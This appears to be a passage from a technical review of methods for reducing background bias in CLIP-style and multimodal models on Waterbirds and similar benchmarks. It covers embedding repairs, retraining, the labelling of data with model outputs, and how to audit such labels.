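For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, plain projection raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6 to 48.1 percent, and calibration raised it to 74.0 percent. Average accuracy rose from 77.3 to 83.6 percent with plain projection but was 78.7 percent with calibration. For ViT-L/14, calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3 to 68.8 percent and left the average almost unchanged.

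RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, gets the directions from a language model. It prompts ChatGPT with "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?", embeds the answers, such as "water background" and "land background", and uses the difference between their embeddings as v. It also prompts ChatGPT for the true characteristics of the birds, such as beak length, and strengthens those directions in the image embedding instead of removing them.

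| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 72.0% | 50.9% |

On Waterbirds, three of the four models lost between 9 and 21 points of overall accuracy, although Adila and colleagues describe the loss across their nine datasets as trivial. ALIGN got worse in both overall and worst-group accuracy. The results also depend on which language model is used. With suggestions from Flan-T5, an older and smaller model, ViT-B/32 reached only 32.4 percent in its worst group. *PRISM* (2025) also uses a language model to suggest misleading scenes, but then learns a projection that brings descriptions of the same class in different scenes closer together.

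### Subtracting the average background

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, replaced projection with translation, which moves all images with the same background by the same amount:

z′ = z − λₐvₐ

Here vₐ is the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length one, and λₐ is the average of z·vₐ over all images with background a. Suppose three lake pictures have water components of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Projection sets all three to zero, while translation subtracts the average and leaves −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Translation therefore keeps the differences between pictures, which helps if the "water" direction also carries some information about the bird. In Lu and colleagues' simplified model, projection does better than translation only when the background direction is almost perfect.

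Translation requires a background label for every image. Lu and colleagues tested two versions: TIE, which uses the true labels, and TIE*, which uses labels predicted by CLIP. Each pair of numbers below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| CLIP version | No repair | TIE (true backgrounds) | TIE* (guessed backgrounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4 / 68.5 | 71.4 / 79.8 | 61.2 / 76.9 |
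| ViT-L/14 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 78.8 / 84.1 | 61.6 / 79.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 80.6 | 53.0 / 83.6 | 34.1 / 81.2 |

The paper highlights the 78.8 percent, but someone with unlabelled photographs would have to use TIE*. With ResNet-50, TIE* did not improve accuracy on the worst group, while Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection reached 64.8 percent in the same comparison.

TIE* is less accurate than TIE because CLIP sometimes guesses the background wrong. A correct guess moves an image almost exactly as the true label would, so the loss should come mainly from images with wrong guesses. With ViT-L/14, accuracy in one group was at least 78.8 percent under TIE but 61.6 percent under TIE*, so CLIP must have misjudged the background in roughly 17 percent or more of that group's images. Lu and colleagues found that a small classifier trained on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds guessed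 well enough for TIE* to nearly match TIE.

These results also depend on the setup. When *SAGE* reran TIE* on ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.6 to only 39.1 percent, and on AltCLIP it fell from 37.2 to 21.0 percent. TIE* involves no training, so different prompts are a likely cause. A later translation method, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), also has one version that receives the background and another that infers it from prompts.

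### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so when projection removes one part, the rest counts for more. For example, an embedding might have three numbers, one each for water, land and another concept, such as a second object in the picture. If the embedding is (0.6, 0, 0.8), its length is 1 and its similarity to the other concept is 0.8. Removing the water and land directions leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which raises that similarity to 1.

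Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, derive the general factor. When the other concept is unrelated to the background, projection multiplies any bias in it by

‖z‖ / ‖z − Pz‖

where Pz is the part of the embedding that projection removes. In the example, the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the two concepts are related, the other bias can grow or shrink.

Their alternative, WRING, rotates the embedding instead of shortening it:

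z′ = z − Pz + ‖Pz‖ w

The vector w has length 1, lies within the background directions and is equally similar to "water" and "land". In the example, z′ is (0.42, 0.42, 0.8). The embedding is now equally similar to both backgrounds, while its length (1) and its similarity to the other concept (0.8) are unchanged.

The factor measures the change in similarity, not the change in errors. Editing an image's embedding multiplies its similarity to every class by the same factor, so the factor can't by itself change which class the model predicts. Editing the class descriptions can change the prediction, because each description has a different factor.

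Removing a bias can also cause errors in a simpler way, when it had been offsetting another bias. Suppose a photo shows a sedan on a city street with a cow beside it. The car adds 0.3 to the score for "city car", the street adds 0.2 and the cow subtracts 0.4. The total is 0.1, and the model is right. Without the street's contribution, the total is −0.1, and the model is wrong. Rotation wouldn't prevent this, since it also neutralises the street's contribution.

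Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models on faces, dogs and clothing. On average, rotation changed the biases that it did not target much less than projection did. They also measured accuracy on CelebA hair colour after removing gender:

| Method | Worst group by gender | Worst group by age | Worst group by skin tone | Accuracy gap by skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 5.3 |
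| Projection | 78.9% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 6.4 |
| WRING | 80.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 8.9 |

WRING's advantage over projection is less than two points for gender and less than one for age. For skin tone it does slightly worse, and it widens the accuracy gap more than projection does. The results therefore support WRING's effect on the bias it targets more clearly than the claim that it leaves other biases unchanged. The paper doesn't test WRING on Waterbirds, so it doesn't show how well rotation would correct background bias, such as that caused by a lake behind a sparrow.

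WRING worked better when it took the background directions from images instead of prompts, but this requires reference images with known groups. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) similarly concluded that CLIP's text embeddings mix in too much other content to be practical for removing bias.

### Choosing a prompt for each image

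*SAGE* leaves the embeddings as they are and does not need to know what the bias is. It starts with 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a …", and inserts the class names into each. For every image and template, it computes a separation score:

separation = highest class similarity − lowest class similarity

*SAGE* classifies the image with the template that gives the largest separation between the class similarities. For example, one template might give a picture similarities of 0.24 to "waterbird" and 0.25 to "landbird", while another gives 0.27 and 0.22. The separations are 0.01 and 0.05, so *SAGE* uses the second template and answers "waterbird".

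The score measures how strongly a template favours one class, but not why. If the picture in the example shows a sparrow on a lake, the second template may separate the classes better because it responds more to the water. *SAGE*'s theoretical argument is that biased templates give the two classes similar scores, but a strong bias can equally well produce a large difference in the wrong direction. The case for the method therefore rests on its results. This table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

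| Model | One standard template | One random template | All 80 templates | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| Average | 36.7% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 44.9% |

Average accuracy over the five models also rose, from 84.1 percent with the standard template to 88.9 percent with *SAGE*. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.2 points, but choosing a template at random gave 3.4 of those, so the selection rule added about 5. Nearly all of that came from three models, and for ResNet-50 a random template worked better than *SAGE*.

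The method takes little compute because it needs only 80 text embeddings per class, which can be reused for every image. Its worst-group accuracy is still below 50 percent for all five models.

### Classifying the object alone

Another repair is to remove a misleading background from the picture. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried the masking method from their CounterAnimal test, which classifies one outlined region on grey, on other benchmarks. Accuracy reached 100 percent on UrbanCars and nearly 100 percent on Waterbirds. But the method uses the correct label to help choose the region, which makes a high score much easier to reach. If a picture has five regions and the classifier guesses randomly between two classes on each, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97 percent, and the method could use the correct label to pick that region. The near-perfect scores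 are therefore weak evidence that masking solves the problem.

Choosing the region by the classifiers' confidence instead works if they are less certain about empty scenery than about objects. However, in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) show that CLIP can give high scores to classes absent from pictures containing only a background. A confident "waterbird" prediction for an empty lake could then override an uncertain "landbird" prediction for a small sparrow.

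The same thing can happen if the segmentation model misses the sparrow. No region isolates the bird, and the answer may depend on the lake even more than with the whole picture. An outline that is too wide includes some of the water, and one that is too narrow may cut off the beak or feet. On a set of generated images with unusual backgrounds, a contrastive model scored 78.5 percent with outlines from a good segmentation model and 71.5 percent with outlines from a weaker one.

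Masking also removes useful context. In Vilas and colleagues' test on ordinary scenes, masking helped LLaVA but hurt InternVL. It takes more computation too, since it requires segmenting every picture and then classifying each region separately.

Peng and colleagues avoid the segmentation model by separating object and background inside CLIP. They compute how much each image patch contributes to the final embedding and estimate how likely the patch is to be background:

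background weight = 1 − the highest probability that the patch matches any class

A weighted average of the contributions gives an embedding for the background alone. The method then subtracts the class probabilities for this background from those for the whole picture. For example, a sparrow on a lake might get 0.6 for waterbird and 0.4 for landbird, while the lake alone gets 0.8 and 0.2. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, so the answer becomes "landbird". The method also combines the object with other backgrounds and includes the results in the final prediction.

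Peng and colleagues report large improvements in both worst-group and average accuracy. However, the bias that the method is supposed to remove may also affect its weights. If CLIP associates water with "waterbird", a patch of water may match that class well and count as part of the object. Like the replacement of location components in Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiment, the method requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies don't provide for proprietary models.

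### Retraining

Retraining can produce the largest improvements, but ordinary training on biased data makes the bias worse. In a comparison that Chuang and colleagues reprint from Zhang and Ré, a linear classifier trained on CLIP ResNet-50's embeddings of the Waterbirds training set scored 93.5 percent on average but only 7.9 percent in the worst group. Because 95 percent of the birds in that set appear on the matching background, training did little to penalize the classifier for relying on the background.

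Zhang and Ré instead trained an adapter, a small network that takes CLIP's embeddings as input, to bring images of the same class closer together. The adapter raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6 to 83.7 percent and lowered average accuracy from 92.2 to 89.4 percent. Training it requires labelled images for the task, so the classification is no longer zero-shot.

AutoBackSwap, the method that Roder and Schweighofer compared with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, changes the training pictures. It detects the object in each picture, fills in the area behind it to get an empty scene, and combines the objects with scenes from other pictures, keeping each object's class label. If the scenes are drawn at random from the whole Waterbirds training set, about 26 percent of the new pictures have a water background, whichever kind of bird they show, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

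Pasting cut-out birds into new scenes requires class labels and accurate outlines, but no background labels. If a cut-out duck keeps a thin border of water, the water moves with it into every new scene and still predicts "waterbird". Mistakes in filling the gap left in the old scene should matter less, because each scene is paired with birds of both classes.

Another method from 2026 trains the image encoder itself to produce representations that do not change with the background. The resulting encoder lost much of its ability to classify scenes. Some loss is expected, because if a gull on a beach and a gull in a car park have the same embedding, that embedding can't be used to distinguish the two scenes. Someone who also wants to search for beaches would have to keep the original encoder. The edits to embeddings avoid this problem, since one can apply them for one task and use the original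 embeddings for the next.

### What each repair requires

| Repair | Knowledge of the bias | Labelled data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | Someone must describe it | None | Embeddings |
| RoboShot | A language model suggests it | None | Embeddings |
| Translation | Someone must describe it | Background labels for TIE, none for TIE* | Embeddings |
| WRING | Someone must name it | Reference images with known groups for the better version | Embeddings |
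| *SAGE* | None | None | Embeddings |
| Masking the object | Only that the background misleads | None, except to reach the best published scores | None beyond its answers and confidence |
| Subtracting the background's score | Only that the background misleads | None | Internal activations |
| Adapter | None | Class labels | Embeddings |
| AutoBackSwap | Only that the background misleads | Class labels | Trains its own classifier |

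The papers on projection, translation, rotation and *SAGE* tested their image repairs only on contrastive models. These repairs do not transfer directly to a multimodal language model, which has no single image embedding to edit or compare with class descriptions. One could remove a background direction from every token of an open model, but the language model might still infer the scene from what remains.

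Masking is easier to transfer between models because it changes only the picture, but a user would need to test it on each model because LLaVA and InternVL showed opposite results. For a proprietary model, the main options are masking and instructions to ignore the scene. Open models can also be trained further. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer relies on something it has learned.

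## Using these models to label data

Most of the retraining repairs need class labels for the training images, and people often get these from a vision-language model because labelling by hand is slow. The model's errors then become part of the training data. When it labels the class, its errors depend on the scene and affect birds in unusual places most. Contrastive models have mostly done well at labelling backgrounds, where the task is to recognise the scene itself.

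### A worked example

Suppose someone uses the Qwen model from the SpurLens tests to label 10,000 bird photographs. Half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95 percent of each class have the matching background. Suppose also that Qwen is as accurate in each group as Hosseini and colleagues found on Waterbirds. This is only an illustration, because those accuracies come from pasted images and a single prompt.

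The number of wrong labels in a group is its size times Qwen's error rate:

| True group | Images | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4,750 | 94.58% | 257 |
| Waterbird on land | 250 | 81.35% | 47 |
| Landbird on water | 250 | 64.02% | 90 |
| Landbird on land | 4,750 | 96.03% | 189 |
| Total | 10,000 | 94.2% | 583 |

The two minority groups make up 5 percent of the images but have 137 of the 583 errors, or 23 percent.

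Someone who uses the data has only Qwen's labels, so it is more useful to sort the same images by label and scene:

| Scene and label | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, "waterbird" | 90 | 4,493 | 98% |
| Water, "landbird" | 160 | 257 | 38% |
| Land, "waterbird" | 189 | 203 | 52% |
| Land, "landbird" | 4,561 | 47 | 99% |

Overall accuracy is 94 percent, yet most of the "landbirds" on water are waterbirds. The reason is the difference in group size. For a small group of n images with accuracy a, and a large group of N images on the same background with error rate e,

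share of labels that are right = a·n / (a·n + e·N)

There are 19 times as many waterbirds on water as landbirds on water, so an error rate of 1 in 19 (5.3 percent) on the waterbirds produces as many wrong labels as there are landbirds. Qwen's error rate for waterbirds on water is 5.4 percent. Even if Qwen labelled every landbird on water correctly, only 49 percent of its "landbird" labels on water would be right. For 90 percent to be right at its current accuracy on landbirds on water, Qwen would have to cut its error rate for waterbirds on water to below 0.4 percent.

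Background bias is therefore not the main cause of the 38 percent. The water should help Qwen recognise waterbirds, so its 257 errors on them must have other causes. Even a model with no background bias and 94.2 percent accuracy in every group would get 46 percent of these labels right. The difference between Qwen's two landbird accuracies shows the bias more clearly.

### What a student learns from the labels

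A student is a model that learns from the labels of another model, the teacher. On the 9,500 photographs with a matching background, recognising the bird and simply following the scene lead to the same answer. Only the other 500 give the student a reason to prefer the bird. The table applies the Waterbirds accuracies of all three multimodal models to those 500 images:

| Source of the labels | Right labels (fit the bird) | Wrong labels (fit the scene) |
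|---|---|---|
| People who make no mistakes | 500 | 0 |
| Qwen | 363 | 137 |
| Llama | 297 | 203 |
| LLaVA | 227 | 273 |

With perfect labels, a student model that recognises the bird matches 500 more labels than one that predicts from the background. With Qwen's labels, this advantage falls to 226 labels, or 2.3 percent of the data. With LLaVA's labels, the student that predicts from the background matches more labels than the one that recognises the bird.

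The effect also depends on the student. A lake is usually easier to recognise than a species of bird, so a student may rely on the scene even with perfect labels. This is more likely when the bird has a smaller advantage over the scene in predicting the labels. A student that can distinguish all four combinations of bird and background could do better than its teacher. Qwen labels 64 percent of landbirds on water correctly, so if its errors are random within that group, this student would learn to call them landbirds. Llama labels only 39 percent correctly, so the student would learn to call them waterbirds.

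Choosing balanced photographs doesn't solve the problem, because the labels would create an association between class and background. If half of each class appeared on each background, 60 percent of the images Qwen labeled "waterbird" would still have a water background.

#### Experiments with biased teachers

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained a weaker teacher model on labelled images, used it to label new images, and trained a stronger student model on those labels. Both models kept their pretrained image encoders and learned only a final classification layer. They tested the students on Waterbirds and three other image sets with misleading cues.

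When the teachers' training images and the students' images had the same small share of minority groups, the students were on average more accurate than their teachers. This gain shrank as the researchers balanced the students' images, because the students became less accurate while the teachers stayed the same. This is surprising because balanced data normally helps. However, a biased teacher makes more mistakes on minority images, and a balanced set contains more of those images.

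Their theory, which uses regression instead of classification, gives a simple version of this result. Let m be the share of minority images in a dataset. If the teacher and student represent the scene in unrelated ways, the extra error from the scene is

teacher: k × (m in the test set − m in the teacher's training set)²

student: k × (m in the student's training set − m in the teacher's training set)²

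where k is the same positive number in both lines. With a teacher trained on 5 percent minority images and a balanced test set, the teacher's extra error is 0.45² × k, or about 0.20k. A student trained on 5 percent minority images has no extra error of this kind, while a student trained on balanced images has as much as the teacher. The student can also do worse than its teacher. With 40 percent minority images for the teacher and 10 percent for the student, the student's extra error is nine times the teacher's.

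These teachers learned the task from labelled images. A zero-shot teacher has no such training set, so users can't use the formula to choose photographs.

#### Copying a repaired teacher

In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's outputs. Debiasing the teacher first may not be enough to prevent bias in the student. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) reports that ordinary distillation often produces a biased student even from a debiased teacher, if the training images contain the misleading association. The student had lower worst-group accuracy than a student debiased directly, without a teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) similarly found that distillation generally weakens a model's resistance to bias, in both image classification and language tasks.

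This makes sense given the 9,500 matched photographs. Even a perfect teacher would give those photographs labels that fit the scene, so a teacher's resistance to background bias shows only in its labels for the few mismatched ones.

Students that also imitate a teacher's internal layers seem to inherit less of the problem. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added misleading handwritten digits to the training images. SubDistill, which matches internal layers, kept accuracy above 90 percent when half of the data contained the digits, while other layer-matching methods lost up to 20 points. Methods that used only the teacher's outputs were less stable. Pseudo-labels also contain only the teacher's outputs, and they carry less information than the probabilities that distillation often uses.

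#### Keeping only confident labels

The common precaution of discarding uncertain labels can remove the images most useful for training a student model. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that CLIP assigns some ImageNet classes far too often and others too rarely, and that a stricter confidence threshold can make this imbalance worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the images on which the student was most confident tended to remove minority images.

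Removing those images can still help when the teacher is biased, because many of them have wrong labels. Liu and colleagues retrained students on their high-confidence images with a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by an average of 21 percent in relative terms across the pairs of models.

*Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) selected the most confident images for each class separately, which prevents a few classes from dominating. Repeated rounds of labelling and training improved CLIP overall and reduced its bias toward certain classes. The study looked at bias between classes, not backgrounds, and the images most confidently labelled "waterbird" could still all have water backgrounds.

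None of these experiments trained a student model on a zero-shot model's labels and then compared the student's accuracy across backgrounds. The claim that such a student would learn to rely on the background is therefore an inference. It is strong for labels like LLaVA's and weaker for labels like Qwen's.

### Testing models against machine-made labels

Wrong labels in a test set distort the scores of every model tested on it. If Qwen's labels served as the correct answers in the example, Qwen would score 100 percent in every group, while a perfect classifier would score 94.2 percent overall. If the testers also used those labels to form the groups, the perfect classifier's worst-group accuracy would be 38 percent, because most of the images labeled as landbirds on water actually show waterbirds.

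The test would also favour models that make the same mistakes as Qwen. A second model with the same accuracy as Qwen in each group, but with errors on unrelated images, would score only about 90 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar effect with text, where language models used as judges favour models that resemble them. None of these studies measured how much a shared background bias raises a model's score on a machine-labelled set of photographs.

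Using a model to suggest corrections is safer than using its labels directly, but the suggestions can still influence the final labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* describes a test on 2,972 difficult ImageNet photographs whose original labels conflicted with newer human ones. For each photograph, annotators saw the original label, the newer label and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources. In about half the cases, they chose GPT-4o's label or added it to the newer human label. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these photographs rose from 34 to 55 percent.

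Many of the human labels were wrong. The annotators rejected the newer label completely for 50.6 percent of the photographs with a single label. But they saw suggestions from GPT-4o and not from most other models, so the suggestions may account for part of the 21-point rise. Hiding the source of a suggestion stops annotators from trusting GPT-4o in particular, but they may still accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have thought of. The researchers recommend using GPT-4o to flag possible errors for people to check, which seems reasonable.

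The mix of images in a batch can also affect the labels. When the same researchers sent photographs in batches of ten from a single class, models often gave the whole batch the same label. GPT-4o's accuracy against the original ImageNet labels was 86.0 percent with single-class batches and 75.8 percent with mixed ones. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 77.0 and 63.5 percent. A folder of photographs from one lake might have a similar effect, although the researchers didn't test this. Shuffling the images before labelling them is an easy precaution.

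### Agreement between two models

A second model can help find wrong labels, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models both have Qwen's accuracies, and a user keeps a "landbird" label for an image with a water background only when both models give it. If their errors are independent within each group, both models label about 102 landbirds and 14 waterbirds as landbirds, so 88 percent of the remaining labels are right. If they make the same mistakes, no labels are removed and the figure stays at 38 percent.

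Even if the two models' errors were independent, some background bias would remain. Both models would mislabel 32 of the 250 landbirds on water as "waterbird", and a user who trusted the labels on which the models agreed would accept those errors.

Research on text models suggests that different models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that errors become more alike as models improve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges of text agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

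*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This doesn't work for landbirds and waterbirds because, with only two options, two wrong answers are always the same. A better measure is how often both models are wrong about the same image within each group, compared with how often this would happen if their errors were independent.

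Combining different kinds of model may help when labeling images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* found that contrastive models tend to do poorly on the same classes, while multimodal language models have more distinct error patterns. But a water background makes both CLIP and Qwen more likely to answer "waterbird", so their agreement about a bird on a lake is weaker evidence than their agreement about the same bird in a forest.

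### Labelling the background and keeping human class labels

Setlur and colleagues found a better use for CLIP's ability to name backgrounds. Their method, Prompting for Robustness (PfR), starts with images that already have human class labels and has two stages:

1. CLIP labels the background of each training image by comparing it with "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest". The human class label and CLIP's background label together put the image in one of four predicted groups.
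2. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings learns to minimise the average loss in whichever predicted group has the highest loss.

The second stage is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds:

minimise over classifiers f: the maximum over predicted groups G of the average loss of f in G

The worst group determines the objective, so doing better on waterbirds on water can't make up for failures on waterbirds on land. People have to supply the class labels and describe the misleading attribute, but they don't have to label the attribute in each image.

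The table compares worst-group accuracies for PfR, ordinary training on the same class labels, and group DRO with the true groups:

| Task | Ordinary training | PfR | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.7% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 54.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 61.4% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| MNLI (text) | 67.3% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

On every task, PfR comes within 3 points of the result obtained with the true groups. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 94.3 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for ordinary training. The background labels may not fully explain PfR's results, since another method in the same comparison reached 90.1 percent on Waterbirds without them.

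#### Why wrong background labels do less harm

The problem of small groups also affects background labels. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. If CLIP named 96.3 percent of backgrounds correctly in each group, its average accuracy in this test, it would wrongly place about 39 waterbirds on water in the predicted group "waterbird on land". Another 54 would belong there, so only 58 percent of the group would be on land.

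But every image in the group would still show a waterbird, because the class labels come from people. The 39 misplaced images reduce the weight that training gives to waterbirds on land, but they don't train the classifier on wrong class labels. With Qwen's class labels, group DRO could be harmful, because it would give extra weight to a group of "landbirds" on water that are mostly waterbirds, and train the classifier to call them landbirds.

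Setlur and colleagues also prove a bound on PfR's worst-group error, which is roughly

√[log(C·K/δ) / n] + error rate for the background

Here C measures how flexible the classifier is, K is the number of groups, n is the number of training images, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound suggests that a background error rate of 3.7 percent should lower accuracy by at most a few points. However, the proof uses the average error rate over all images when it needs the share of misplaced images within each group. In the example, that share is 42 percent in the predicted group "waterbird on land", so the results in the table are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

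### Tuning prompts with guessed backgrounds

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use the same idea to adjust CLIP's class descriptions. They put a few learnable vectors in front of each class name in place of words such as "a photo of a", and leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. CLIP guesses the background of each training image, and each image in group g then gets a weight proportional to

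(1 / N_g) × exp[η (1 − p_g)]

where N_g is the number of images in the group, p_g is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class, and η controls how much extra weight difficult groups receive. The first factor gives small and large groups equal total weight. The second raises the weight of groups on which the model does badly. For example, with η = 2 and average probabilities of 0.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.5 for waterbirds on land, the second group gets about 69 percent of the total weight for waterbirds, however few images it has. The method updates the weights during training.

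The worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds was 43.2 percent without training, 58.4 percent with ordinary prompt tuning and 86.5 percent with the debiased version. Group DRO with true background labels reached 87.4 percent. The debiased method still requires human class labels for the training images and someone to name the misleading attribute, despite the words "without Annotations" in the paper's title.

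In the same paper, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model named the background correctly for only 72.0 percent of images in its worst group, compared with 90.6 percent in Setlur and colleagues' test. The prompts were similar ("a photo of a bird on water" instead of "Bird in front of water"), but small differences in wording may matter too. The good final result suggests that the training can work despite many wrong background labels, but users should still check a sample of them before relying on the method.

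### Chest drains in X-rays

Setlur and colleagues also tried PfR on pneumothorax detection. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drainage tube. A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax may therefore learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The tube is a spurious attribute, like a lake behind a bird, although it is not a background.

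No public labels showed which X-rays contained a drain, so the researchers used GPT-4V to label 2,400 images from the ChestX-ray14 collection. They gave the model a human-written explanation of where such tubes usually lie and asked it to describe any tubes before answering yes or no. The diagnoses came from the existing dataset.

An ordinary classifier averaged 76.1 percent but scored 51.8 percent in its worst group. PfR raised the worst-group score to 68.6 percent and left the average almost unchanged at 76.7 percent. Unlike in Waterbirds, the worst group was not the smallest.

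These results are less certain than those on Waterbirds, because Setlur and colleagues expected some of GPT-4V's drain labels to be wrong and had no human labels to compare them with. Random mistakes would mix the groups and probably make the gap look too small. But GPT-4V might also be more likely to report a drain when it detects signs of a pneumothorax, which the prompt mentions. The group "pneumothorax without a drain" would then contain mostly faint cases, which are hard for any classifier, and a gap could appear even if the classifier ignored drains. A radiologist could test for this by checking a few hundred of the X-rays for drains.

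### How to audit a set of labels

An ordinary random sample is a poor way to check for background bias. In the example with 10,000 photographs, a random sample of 1,540 would contain only about 39 landbirds on water. At 64 percent accuracy, the margin of error for that group would be about 15 percentage points. Taking 385 images from each of the four groups takes the same amount of labelling and gives every group a margin of at most 5 points.

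The usual formula for the number of images per group is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. If the accuracy is unknown, p = 0.5 gives the largest sample. A margin of 5 points then takes 385 images per group, and a margin of 3 points takes 1,068. The difference between two groups has a wider margin, about 7 points if each group has a margin of 5. If a group contains only N images in total, a smaller sample is enough:

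adjusted n = n / [1 + (n − 1)/N]

For the 250 landbirds on water, this reduces 385 to 152.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true groups before labelling the images. If a reliable set of similar photographs with known classes exists, one can draw equally from its four groups. Otherwise, the audit can start from the model's own labels:

1. Shuffle the images, run the model with the same prompt and batch size as in the real task, and sort the results into four cells by class label and background.
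2. Draw the same number of images at random from each cell.
3. Have two people label the bird and the background separately, without access to the model's answers. If possible, cover the background while they label the bird. People use the scene too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* notes that people often identify European polecats by their surroundings because the animals look so much like domestic ferrets.
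4. Report the share of right labels in each cell with its margin of error.
5. Estimate the accuracy in each true group by scaling the results up to the size of the cells.

The last step matters because the share of correct labels in a cell differs from the accuracy in a group. In the example, the people would find landbirds in about 38 percent of the 417 images on water that the model labeled "landbird", or about 160 images, and in about 2 percent of the 4,583 it labeled "waterbird", or about 90. The model's accuracy on landbirds on water is therefore about 160 / (160 + 90), or 64 percent.

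This estimate can be very imprecise. A sample of 385 images from the large cell would contain only seven or eight landbirds, so the estimate of 90 has a margin of error of about 63, and the accuracy could be from 51 to 86 percent. Checking four times as many images from that cell would halve the margin.

If the audit finds many errors, the best place to start correcting them is among images whose label and background don't match. In the example, these two cells contain 809 images, or 8 percent of the data, but 446 of the 583 wrong labels. Checking them all by hand would raise overall accuracy from 94.2 to 98.6 percent and make a test set much fairer. It would not fix the other 137 errors, which are minority birds whose wrong labels match the scene, such as a sparrow on a lake labeled "waterbird". These matter for training because they are the errors that teach a student model to follow the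 background, and they are scattered among more than 9,000 images.
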